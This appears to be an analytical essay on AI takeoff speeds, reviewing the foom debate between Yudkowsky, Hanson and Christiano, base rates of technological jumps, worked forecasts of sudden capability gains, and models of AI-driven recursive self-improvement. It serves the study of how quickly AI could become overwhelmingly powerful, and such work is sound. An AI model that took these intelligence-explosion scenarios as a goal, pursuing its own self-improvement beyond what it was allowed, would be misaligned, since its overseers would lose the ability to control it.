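The dispute is older than AlphaGo. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who studies the risks of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a single AI system could suddenly outstrip the rest of the world, an event known as "foom". According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected gradual change like that of the Industrial Revolution, with each invention making the next ones possible. Yudkowsky thought an AI that could improve its own design might advance very quickly. He also argued that humans owe much of their lead over chimpanzees to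 a better brain architecture. Hanson attributed that lead to a one-time gain from the ability to accumulate knowledge through culture.

### Yudkowsky's case

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. Hanson had held that an AI's ability comes mostly from accumulated knowledge of each field and from specialised parts that many companies develop and sell to one another. If so, a program that does not use this knowledge should play badly, and no single laboratory should get far ahead. AlphaGo Zero used none of the centuries of human Go theory and was stronger than every earlier version. Yudkowsky concluded that a simple, general learning method can replace a great deal of human knowledge. He added that Go programs went from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without any program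 redesigning itself.

In 2021 he made a related argument about trends, which Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes:

1. AlphaGo contained very little that was new compared with earlier AI systems.
2. Its playing strength still broke the trend.
3. Therefore, a system can share nearly all its technology with its predecessors and be far more capable. Smooth progress in methods does not guarantee smooth progress in ability.

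The conclusion is right about methods, but DeepMind also had a much larger team and far more computing power than earlier Go programmers. AlphaGo therefore shows that ability can jump when effort increases sharply, which is less surprising than a jump from a small change in inputs.

Another question on Issawiki is whether there was a jump inside DeepMind, and how good its second-best attempt was. Tests of AlphaGo with parts removed partly answer this. With the policy network but no value network, the single-machine version scored 2,416, or 487 points above Crazy Stone. Adding the value network raised the score by another 474 points. If DeepMind had published the weaker version first, the public record would have shown two jumps of about two years of progress each, instead of one of about four. But the tests used cut-down copies of the finished program, so they don't show the order in which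 the team made its progress.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson agreed that an AI-based economy could grow faster than today's, but he doubted that one small system could overtake the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the whole economy. Computer scientists have long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. Yet they solve most practical problems with complicated combinations of tools, in which the details matter more than any one component. AlphaGo Zero added one more simple tool, so in Hanson's view its success gave little evidence about how many more tools general intelligence requires, or whether any simple set would be enough.

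One reader objected that AlphaGo Zero did more than add a tool, because it removed complicated parts from an existing system and made it stronger. Hanson did not think AlphaGo Zero gave a bigger advantage over a wider range of tasks than earlier tools had. Another reader, who leaned towards Hanson, said that a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex would change his mind.

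Language models have since provided some of that evidence. A single Transformer can write programs, solve mathematics problems and translate without developers designing a separate network for each task. This is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But the software around a model, called a harness, still matters a lot, as Hanson would have predicted. A different harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 percentage points.

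Go also suits this kind of learning unusually well, because a program can simulate any game exactly. AlphaGo Zero played its five million training games at 19 a second. A person playing ten games a day would need almost 1,400 years to play as many. AlphaGo Zero learned quickly partly because its practice required only computing power, and no one can simulate a company or a drug trial as easily and accurately.

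Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, but pointed out that people had still needed centuries to learn it. If Hanson's side now believed the real world would be much harder for an AI to learn quickly, he wanted them to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

### Christiano's case for gradual change

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a different reason to expect gradual progress. In the debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, "takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming influence. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that it would be slow because it's easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. With what he said about Go in a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, the argument runs:

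1. Big jumps happen where few people have tried and little money is at stake, because easy improvements are still available.
2. When an advance would be very valuable, many teams look for it, and one of them usually gets a slightly worse version working first.
3. AI will be a crowded and well-funded field long before it can transform the world.
4. Therefore, somewhat weaker systems will already have changed the world a great deal before the most powerful ones arrive.

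Christiano made "slow" precise by predicting that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Even this slow takeoff would be the fastest economic change in history. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year (2^(1/4) = 1.19), whereas at 3.5% a year, close to the recent rate, doubling takes about 20 years.

His argument didn't depend on AlphaGo's jump being small. During the exchange, he raised his estimate of how far ahead of the old trend DeepMind's later Go programs were, from about five years to about ten. He explained that progress in Go had depended on individual programmers until a large laboratory took over, and that such a change couldn't happen in an industry already spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

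Yudkowsky replied that a field can attract heavy investment while some problems within it get little attention. Many companies were investing billions in software in 2015, but no other team of about 15 people with Google's hardware was building a program like AlphaGo. He also gave the Wright brothers' airplane and the first nuclear reactor as examples of prototypes that came from outside the areas where most investment was going.

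The reactor also illustrates a threshold. In a chain reaction, each generation of neutrons is k times as large as the last, so after n generations the population has changed by a factor of k^n. After 10,000 generations, it shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size if k is 0.999, but grows about 22,000-fold if k is 1.001. A 0.2% change in k is therefore enough to turn a reaction that dies out into one that explodes. This example shows that a continuous change in an input can produce an abrupt change in the result, but it doesn't show that AI has such a threshold. Someone who could measure k would also be able to predict the change.

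Christiano answered that nuclear weapons were the most extreme case he knew of. Even they took years to develop and came from a country responsible for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. He expected no sudden change when machines overtook people at AI research, because at that point the machines would be about as productive as people.

### What the record shows so far

| Prediction | Made by | Record by late 2026 |
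|---|---|---|
| No single team gets far ahead across many tasks | Hanson | Holds so far. The lead on Epoch AI's index passed between OpenAI and Anthropic during 2026. |
| Broad ability requires complex combinations of many tools | Hanson | Weaker than in 2017. One language model handles many subjects, though with other software around it. |
| Coding assistants improve step by step from a nearly useless start | Christiano | Largely borne out. METR's time horizon for software tasks kept doubling, and the pace quickened. |
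| World output grows 10% in some year before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful | Christiano | No such year yet. |
| A small change in design produces a sudden, broad gain in ability | Yudkowsky allows it at any time | Not seen on the general index. |

Christiano deserves more credit than Yudkowsky for anticipating the steady record, because his near-term predictions were riskier. In 2021 he expected the value of OpenAI's coding model Codex to grow along a smooth curve. Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. Christiano complained during the exchange that neither fast nor smooth progress could be much evidence for or against a view that allows almost any path.

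Yudkowsky's and Christiano's economic predictions are harder to test, because ordinary growth today fits both. Yudkowsky expected regulation and slow adoption to keep output close to its trend until AI could bypass them, and neither he nor Christiano expects today's systems to have doubled the economy.

The two also disagreed about how surprising AlphaGo had been. Yudkowsky recalled that expert forecasters gave it a 20% chance against Lee Sedol. A later check found that two forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, put the chance at about 65% the day before the match. AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui was already public by then, so these figures don't measure how surprising the earlier jump was.

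Christiano's claim about neglected fields fits the cases measured so far. Few programmers worked on Go, which saw a jump equal to several years of progress, while language models have many developers and have seen smaller jumps. But part of this pattern comes from measuring jumps in years of progress, which makes the same advance look smaller in a fast-moving field. Jumps in crowded fields may therefore be just as large in absolute terms.

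The Transformer is a harder case for both Yudkowsky and Christiano. It came from Google, one of the largest companies in the field, and its advantage grew with scale. When Yudkowsky asked whether Transformers would make Christiano's graphs jump, Christiano said not by much, partly because researchers had not yet begun testing the tasks where Transformers helped most. Yudkowsky answered that a decisive AI design might start the same way, with faster improvement on neglected tasks but no big gain on familiar ones. If he is right, benchmark results could fail to show the most important advance at first.

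### A jump from outside language models

Steven Byrnes, who studies how future AI might work like the brain, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that the smooth progress of language models is weak evidence about the final step, because a different kind of AI will take it. His argument starts with the human brain, a single design, specified by a fairly small genome, that learned to farm, do science and build rockets. He infers that a fairly simple method underlies this ability, and that language models lack this method because they get most of their power from imitating human text.

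Byrnes then compares the undiscovered method to AlphaZero, which started from nothing. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but going from there to far beyond human level takes little more. A new method would also attract little attention until it could do something language models can't. He therefore expects the step from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence to take at most about 30 person-years of research and two calendar years. This jump would not depend on an AI improving itself. He thinks human-level AI would need only about one gaming graphics card, even for training.

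Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could be very profitable. His counterexamples include Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction.

Critics replied that an early version of the new method would probably be inefficient. It might need a thousand times as much compute as the brain, but companies could run it in the huge data centers they already have. They could also combine it with language models. Either way, useful but weaker systems would come first, as Christiano predicted. Another objection is that evolution improves brains in small steps, each of which has to be useful. If the brain's method consists of twenty separate innovations, researchers might find a few, build a weak form of AGI and then need years to find the rest.

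Neither objection is decisive. Someone who copies a finished steam engine piece by piece may have a machine that does nothing until the last piece is in place, even though the engine's inventors improved it gradually. Byrnes also thinks that adding imitation would hold the new method back, and that a mixture no better than a language model would not count as an early version of the breakthrough.

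The comparison with AlphaZero is more useful when it includes compute. AlphaGo Zero rose from about 2,400 to 4,000 Elo points between hours 15 and 40 of one training run. It therefore passed the best humans with less than three times the training it had at hour 15, which supports Byrnes. However, the final version used a larger network and trained for longer. One critic estimated that going from a skilled human level to far above the best player would take 30 to 300 times as much compute if each program were well designed for the compute it used.

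Whether that range implies a jump depends on how much compute the first human-level system uses. If it already uses a company's largest data center, the company can't quickly buy 30 to 300 times as much. Training budgets for notable language models have grown about fourfold a year, and at that rate the increase would take two and a half to four years. If the first system runs on one gaming card, its developers could rent 300 cards within days. Byrnes's case for a sharp jump depends heavily on his low estimate of compute, which nobody can test until such a method exists.

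In July 2026 Byrnes added that the usual story of language models improving through a long series of better algorithms is somewhat misleading. Gundlach and colleagues' results partly support this. The change from LSTM to Transformer accounts for about 72% of the total gain they estimated, measured on a logarithmic scale, so one idea can outweigh years of smaller ones. But the Transformer's benefit grew over several years as budgets grew, which gave other companies time to adopt it.

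Language models have kept improving since Byrnes first published his argument. GPT-6 Astra solves many puzzles whose rules it has to discover, which weakens the claim that such systems mainly repeat what people already know. But none of the models Hong tested met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, so Byrnes could still be right that language models will never run a large project alone.

### Does architecture search resemble Go?

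Xu and colleagues' original title invited readers to expect from architecture search what DeepMind had achieved in Go. The next table compares the two.

| Feature | Go | Architecture search | Effect on the chance of a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Exact rules, win or loss | Test scores that vary with the random seed | Lowers it |
| Cost of a trial | Five million games in three days | 1,773 small training runs in about 10,000 GPU-hours | Lowers it |
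| What a success improves | The player that generates the next games | A design, while the program that proposes designs stays the same | Lowers it |
| Target | Beat the best player at a fixed game | Do better on many tasks, at any size | Could go either way |
| Competition | Individuals and small groups | Universities and the largest AI companies | Lowers it |
| Human work per trial | None | Almost none | Raises it |

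Improvements can be measured much faster in Go than in language-model design. Suppose a new Go program truly wins 55% of its games against the old one. Over n games, the standard error of its win rate is about 0.5/√n, so after 400 games the five-point margin above 50% is twice the standard error. At the speed of AlphaGo Zero's self-play, 400 games take about 21 seconds. Detecting a one-point difference between two language-model designs with the same confidence can take sixteen training runs.

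Self-play also gave AlphaGo Zero a better opponent every time it improved. ASI-Arch had no such loop, since the language models that proposed its designs did not run on the architectures it discovered. Its success rate stayed nearly constant, and about half the ideas in its winning designs came from human papers. In its reliance on human work, it resembles the original AlphaGo, which learned from human games, more than AlphaGo Zero, the program that impressed Yudkowsky. A company could create such a loop by rebuilding the proposing model with each better design, but that would require a large training run each time.

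Architecture search is less likely to produce a dramatic moment because its target is open-ended, with no champion to beat. Go programs passed the whole professional range within a few years, while Context-First DeltaNet's small saving in compute doesn't pass a comparable threshold. But there is no known limit to how much architectures can improve, and a design whose advantage grows with scale, like the Transformer's, could eventually be worth far more than any Go program. ASI-Arch would probably have missed such a design, since it chose designs by their performance at 20 million parameters.

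Competition favors small steps for the reason Christiano gives. Researchers publish new forms of linear attention every year, so a slightly worse version of any discovery probably exists already. But Yudkowsky's point about empty corners also applies. Although many people design architectures, few had let language models run the whole search before 2025. If a company gave such a search a large share of its computing power, effort would rise suddenly, as it did when DeepMind took up Go.

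Running more trials alone would help much less than adding hardware helped AlphaGo. In a search that doesn't learn, running a hundred times as many trials as ASI-Arch did would raise the expected best design from 3.4 to only about 4.5 standard deviations above the average. To get a jump from the extra compute, the company would have to build a search that learns from its failures, or test its designs at sizes where an advantage like the Transformer's becomes visible.

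## Putting the possibility of a jump into a forecast

A forecaster can allow for a jump without settling the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano. The forecast needs estimates of how likely a jump is each year and how large it would be. The history of other technologies provides a rough initial estimate of the yearly likelihood.

### How often other technologies jump

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported on AI Impacts' search through 37 technological trends (38 by Grace's later count). Ten events each brought more than a century of progress at the old rate and clearly broke with the earlier trend. They include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons. Because one event can count in several trends, these ten produced 14 jumps in 12 of the 38 trends (32%).

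For a forecast, the yearly rate matters more than the share of trends with a jump this large. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance per year of such a jump, or about 1% per decade. AI Impacts also gives a rate of about 0.02% across all years of all its metrics, but a few records with thousands of years of poor data pull that figure down.

Both rates come from a biased sample. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so AI Impacts treats its results as a loose upper bound. But the researchers covered only part of some trends' histories, so they may have missed some jumps.

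The type of measure also matters. Sixteen of the trends track one feature of a product, such as the size of ships, and these averaged two jumps of a century or more per trend, including the doubtful cases. Six track something closer to a product's whole purpose, such as the amount of cotton a person can gin in a day, and none of these had a jump that large. A single AI benchmark is more like the first group, and a general capability index is more like the second.

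Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection problem. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had not been looking for jumps, read about each one and judged that 12 had seen a big jump. He guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which makes 4 in 50, or 8%. On average, the first big jump came 88 years after 1750, or after the technology's beginnings if those were later, which implies a chance of roughly 1% a year. Multiplying the 8% by the 1% gives about 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts' rate. For AI he raised the figures to a 30% chance that it will ever have such a jump and 2% a year if it does, or 0.6% a year overall. He admitted having no principled method for this adjustment.

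One weakness of Sempere's estimate is that it depends on one person's reading of encyclopedia articles, and he acknowledged that someone interested in jumps may see too many. His guess of one third has some support. Of the eight technologies that he and AI Impacts had both examined, seven looked like big jumps to him, and AI Impacts had found jumps in three. A harder problem is that the categories differ in breadth. A field as broad as robotics has many more places for a jump to occur than a product as narrow as the condom, and it isn't clear which of them AI resembles.

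The biggest difficulty is that these historical rates are for jumps equal to a century or more of progress, so they are little help in estimating the chance of a two-year jump. Epoch AI's capability index has been rising by about 14 points a year. At that pace, a century of progress would be about 1,400 points, and the index has gained about 40 since GPT-4.

Grace's results also show that large, clear jumps supplied an average of 14% of all the progress in a trend, a figure that suits a fast-moving field better than one based on calendar time. If 14% of the next 60 points on an AI index also came from jumps, each of 30 points, that would be 8.4 points, or 0.28 jumps on average. If those 60 points take four years, the rate is about 7% a year, seventy times the calendar-based figure. This calculation assumes that the chance of a jump depends on how much progress a field makes, not on how many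 years pass. The 14% also comes from trends chosen for their jumps, so 7% is probably too high.

The index's record is too short to give a precise estimate of the yearly chance of a jump. It covers nearly five years and has no clear jump of two years or more. If the chance were 1% a year, the probability of seeing no jump in five years would be 95%. At 5% a year it would be 77%, and at 16% it would still be 42%.

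### A worked forecast

Suppose a target lies 60 points above today's best model and the trend gives 15 points a year. Without jumps, AI reaches the target in four years. Now add a 5% chance each year of a 30-point jump on top of the trend. A jump in the first two years brings arrival forward to the end of year two, because two years of ordinary progress supply the other 30 points. A jump in year three or four takes the index straight to the target. The chance of arriving early is therefore the chance of at least one jump in four years:

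1 − 0.95^4 = 18.5%.

The chance of arriving by the end of year two is 1 − 0.95^2, or about 10%. The median is still four years, because more than 80% of the probability lies there. The average falls only to 3.7 years.

| Yearly chance of a 30-point jump | Basis | Arrival by year 2 | Arrival before year 4 ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | AI Impacts' rate for century-sized jumps | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 0.6% | Sempere's adjusted rate for AI | 1.2% | 2.4% |
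| 5% | Invented example | 10% | 18.5% |
| 7% | Jumps as 14% of progress | 14% | 25% |
| 16% | Level at which the median moves | 29% | 50% |

A forecaster who gives only a median would therefore publish the same date for any yearly chance of a jump below about 16%. Changing that chance still changes the early part of the distribution, which matters most to people who need time to prepare.

This calculation can count the same jump twice. If the 15-point trend already includes past jumps, the forecaster should lower the ordinary rate before adding new ones. Jumps of 30 points with a yearly chance of 5% add an average of 1.5 points a year, which leaves 13.5 points a year of ordinary progress. The median then moves later, to 4.4 years. With a single jump, arrival can come in 2.2 years at the earliest, and the chance of arriving by then is about 11%.

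If a forecaster knows that the rate has permanently doubled to 30 points a year, the median wait falls from four years to two. A doubled rate cuts more time from the wait when the target is further away. For a target 150 points away, it cuts the wait from ten years to five, while a jump cuts it to eight. For the original target, a 20% chance of a doubled rate leaves the median at four years, just as a small chance of a jump does.

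*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a pilot study, published by METR in August 2025, on the chance of a large change of slope. Forecasters estimated the chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records).

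### When better AI speeds up research

The most discussed reason to expect a change of slope is research feedback. A simple model needs only two quantities. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much training compute to reach the same ability. Let R be research effort, from people and AI together. Then

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β,

where c is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find.

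If only people do the research, R stays fixed unless companies hire more researchers, and with R fixed, growth slows as A rises. If better AI adds to research effort, so that R grows in proportion to A^s, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λs − β). When λs is greater than β, the added research effort more than offsets the rising difficulty, and progress accelerates without any new people or chips. When λs is smaller than β, progress still slows, but less than it would without the feedback.

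The next table shows how many months each doubling of A takes in an invented example. Every doubling requires 40% more work than the one before. Each doubling makes research 20% faster in the second column and 60% faster in the third.

| Doubling | Research 20% faster | Research 60% faster | 60% faster, but compute for experiments is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 14.0 | 10.5 | 13.3 |
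| Third | 16.3 | 9.2 | 14.7 |
| Fourth | 19.1 | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| Fifth | 22.2 | 7.0 | 18.0 |

Taken literally, the third column implies infinitely many doublings within eight years. Real algorithms would reach some limit first, so the size of the acceleration depends on how far away that limit is.

The model also shows why fully automating research does not guarantee an explosion. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause one. Cunningham and colleagues argue that it may not if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort.

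Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, have developed several models of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues report that Eth and Davidson (2025) examined past progress in software and concluded that it does not sustain an acceleration without the extra loop in which AI does research. In a 2026 paper, Davidson and different co-authors added money to the model. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for chips and data for the next generation, so progress can accelerate even if the research loop alone is too weak.

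In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden tried to estimate how large an acceleration could be. They ran a simulation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, including how far software could improve before reaching its limits. Their range for that quantity came from interviews in which people guessed the possible gains. In an online discussion, one of the two called these guesses especially speculative and agreed that it would be fair to use a much wider range, and so to put more probability on dramatic outcomes. Because the result depends so heavily on a guessed ceiling, it is better used to compare scenarios than to give a precise probability.

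### Limits on the feedback

The last column of the table shows what happens when research also needs compute for experiments, assuming that the pace of research is proportional to the square root of the product of AI's research ability and the available compute. If compute is fixed, a 60% gain in ability raises the pace by only 26% (√1.6 = 1.26). Each doubling still needs 40% more work than the one before, so progress slows down instead of speeding up.

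Experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and final training runs took the other 10%, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Even so, the need for experiments might not limit progress, because better researchers might learn more from each run or test ideas on smaller models. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well research labor can replace compute for experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

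The limit also depends on holding compute fixed, as the definition of a self-sustaining acceleration requires. In practice, the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Research could keep speeding up while this growth lasts, but the speedup would depend on continued investment, electricity and chip production. Cunningham and colleagues note that opposition from local residents led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

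People can be a bottleneck as well. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that reviewing code has become the constraint at Anthropic now that Claude produces so much of it. The general rule is called Amdahl's law. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s).

If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project finishes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, the project would only finish twice as fast.

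For similar reasons, progress may come in spurts. Some algorithms have limited room for improvement. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become only twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as it does for code that runs trained models, and less where it takes many, as it does for new architectures. ASI-Arch and its successors work on new architectures. An agent that makes the easy improvements first could produce a few months of very fast progress and then slow down.

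*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The low apples are picked first, so an agent's first few gains on a new problem are a poor guide to its later ones.

Feedback could also improve AI's research skills more than its other skills. If so, progress would speed up first in programming and mathematics, while work that is harder to check would lag. A capability index weighted towards mathematics and code would then show faster progress than the economy as a whole.

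### What the companies and outsiders measured in 2026

Most of the evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from companies that sell AI. Cunningham and colleagues collected the main figures.

| Measurement | Result | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8 times as many | Anthropic |
| Productivity gain from using Claude | About fourfold | Anthropic's staff |
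| Choosing better next steps in AI research than human researchers | 64% for Claude Mythos Preview, 50% for 2025 models | Anthropic |
| Share of research compute spent on AI coding | Grew 100-fold in six months | OpenAI |
| Productivity gain among technical workers | 1.4-fold to 2-fold | Workers surveyed by METR |

These figures measure different things. The code figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which describes a change from chatbots that wrote short snippets to agents that write entire files. More code per engineer does not mean an equal increase in discoveries, because some of the code may be longer than necessary or serve experiments that fail. OpenAI's figure measures spending, and it could grow 100-fold because it started from very little. Still, spending is harder to fake than a survey answer, and it shows that the company thinks the tools are worth paying for.

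METR's survey comes from outside the companies, but the workers still estimated their own gains. Such estimates can be badly wrong, so a controlled trial is much better evidence. A METR trial published in 2025 found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the trial is now mainly useful as a warning about self-assessment.

METR also ran a direct test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR estimated that a further 1% gain took people about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labor. At that rate, the whole 33-fold gain would take about 5,600 hours of work, nearly three years for one person.

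METR then gave six AI models the code from the 78th record and a budget of up to $10,000 each. It estimates that $10,000 of human work would produce a gain of about four percentage points, but stresses that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain. So far, agents have made only small contributions. The test is hard because people had already found the easy gains, but unlike the surveys, it measures a result that anyone can check.

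Cunningham and colleagues used such figures to estimate whether research feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. Their condition is

return to research × research gain per index point × 6.5 > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, which makes the return about 1. The 6.5 comes from Epoch AI's index, on which multiplying training compute by 2.72 adds about 6.5 points, so a doubling adds about 4.5. With these values, the condition holds only if each extra index point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least about 15% more productive.

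The actual gain appears to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when coding agents were new and the benefits of AI were still in doubt. If productivity grew fourfold over those 16 points, the gain was about 9% per point. Productivity would have had to grow about twelvefold to meet the condition. The gains from METR's survey work out to only 2% to 4% per point.

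This comparison suggests that the feedback was too weak on average, but the result depends on the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is uncertain. The next table repeats the calculation with other published estimates of that rate, keeping everything else the same.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
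| 1.5-fold | Initial training of small models | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training of frontier models | 18% |
| 3-fold | Estimate used by Cunningham and colleagues | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages, highest estimate | 7% |

With tenfold growth, the 9% implied by Anthropic's survey would be enough, but the 2% to 4% from METR's survey would not. The average also doesn't show whether the gain per point has risen recently. If productivity rose by half over the first eight points and reached four times its starting level over the next eight, the later gain was 12% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is growing.

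Two co-authors of METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) describe its calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find any of the possible bottlenecks convincing enough to rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate is best read as evidence that self-sustaining acceleration had probably not begun on average by mid-2026, and it provides little evidence about 2028. Jack Clark of Anthropic gives a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. That would be automation, but it would meet the condition for acceleration only if the gains exceeded the growing difficulty of further progress.

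### Updating on the next claimed breakthrough

When a team announces the next "AlphaGo moment", a forecaster can handle it in five steps:

1. Write down the forecast before reading the claim in detail, including the yearly chance of a jump and the expected slope.
2. Convert the result into the units of the forecast. For a new architecture, this means finding how much compute it saves and then how many index points the saving is worth.
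3. Estimate how likely the same evidence would be if there had been a jump, and how likely if there had not. The ratio of the two is the strength of the evidence.
4. Multiply the earlier odds of a jump by this ratio.
5. Move the arrival date for a jump, change the slope for a lasting change of pace, and check again when the next few results arrive.

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 5% chance that this year has brought a jump. A company then announces a breakthrough based on its own tests. If companies do this in 80% of years with a jump and 40% of years without one, the announcement is twice as likely in a year with a jump, and it raises the chance only to 9.5%. Suppose instead that outside testers find a large lead across many benchmarks, a result they would get in 60% of years with a jump and 3% of years without. That result is 20 times as likely in a year with a jump, and on its own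 it would raise the chance from 5% to 51%. These percentages are invented, but a claim that companies often make in years without a jump can't change a forecast much.

For architectures, the second step is a short calculation. A design that cuts the compute needed by a factor of k is worth about

6.5 × ln k

index points, if the saving carries over to frontier models. A factor of 2 gives 4.5 points. Context-First DeltaNet's estimated savings of 1.04 to 1.17 would give between a quarter of a point and one point, which is less than a month of progress at 15 points a year. The 30-point jump in the forecast example would require a factor of about 100, a little more than the 77-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for the Transformer at 2017 compute levels.

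These values are upper limits for most new designs. The trend already includes steady algorithmic improvement, so a forecaster who adds each new algorithm separately will count the same progress twice. The forecast should move earlier only if a design's saving is well above the usual yearly gain or does not displace other improvements.

The following table applies the procedure to the target that lies 60 points and four years away.

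| New result | Reasonable change to the forecast |
|---|---|
| A record on one benchmark, or with the developer's own harness | None |
| A design that beats its baseline at one model size, with one seed | None |
| A rising count of "discoveries" above a fixed bar | None |
| A design that halves the compute needed at three or more sizes, and works in a frontier model | Up to four months sooner |
| A model three months ahead of the trend on a broad index | At most three months sooner |
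| Independent tests that put a model 30 points above the trend | About two years sooner, with a higher chance of a faster slope |
| A year of records that pull away from the old line at twice its slope | Remaining time cut in half |
| A controlled trial in which research productivity rises by more than 15% per index point | No immediate change of date, but roughly double the chance of a faster slope |

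Jumps often come with a steeper slope, which is why the large jump in the table changes both. Grace noticed sharp changes of pace in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. Since 20 trends had a jump of ten years or more, most trends with a jump also had a change of pace coincide with one. But several had many jumps, so the chance that any single jump comes with a change of pace is lower. Grace described the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking.

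A forecaster can't tell from a single result whether it reflects a one-time jump or a lasting change in the rate of progress, and needs at least two later results to do so. A forecaster who has to publish a date before then can assign a probability to each possibility and report the full distribution of dates.

If a much-discussed architecture does not work at scale, the forecast probability of a future jump should fall only slightly, because most new architectures fail whether or not a jump is coming. A long series of well-funded searches that all failed would be stronger evidence against a jump.

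### How much warning to expect

The chance of a jump matters for planning mainly because a jump would shorten the warning. Suppose a government needs two years to prepare for a system at the target level and decides to start when the best model is 30 points below that level. On the steady trend of 15 points a year, it would have exactly two years. If there is also a 5% chance each year of a 30-point jump, there is about a 10% chance that it will have less time, and a jump just after it starts preparing would leave it none.

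To keep the full notice even if one jump occurs, the trigger has to be at a distance of

years of notice × yearly rate + size of the jump.

Here that is 2 × 15 + 30 = 60 points, so preparations would have to begin at once. If the slope doubled instead, the original 30-point trigger would give one year's notice. Starting early costs money and may prove unnecessary, so the right trigger depends on how that cost compares with the damage from being late. A 10% risk can justify a cheap measure but may not justify an expensive one without better evidence.

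Research feedback may also begin before anyone can see it in the scores. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this with a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics, that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress becomes harder. When this number is above 1, the effect of each improvement grows from one generation of AI to the next, even if the first few generations look ordinary. In the invented research example, the accelerating case completes two doublings in 22.5 months, compared with 24 at a constant pace. Normal variation between releases could easily hide that six-week difference.

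Measuring the research process could therefore give earlier warning than another capability score. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how much they spend on AI for research and on experiments, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. These figures would show whether the gain per index point was approaching the threshold. Outsiders currently have almost no data on spending on AI for research.

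Some jumps can also be predicted from a trend that few people watch. The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. Airplanes had been getting faster for years, but this did not affect the transatlantic record until one could fly far enough. Grace points out that the same was true of the first intercontinental missiles, and that someone following the speed and range of rockets could have predicted that jump. The equivalent in AI would be a method that performs worse than the best models but improves faster with scale, or one that cannot yet do a necessary part of the task. Anyone who tracks only the best models would miss such a method until it took the lead.
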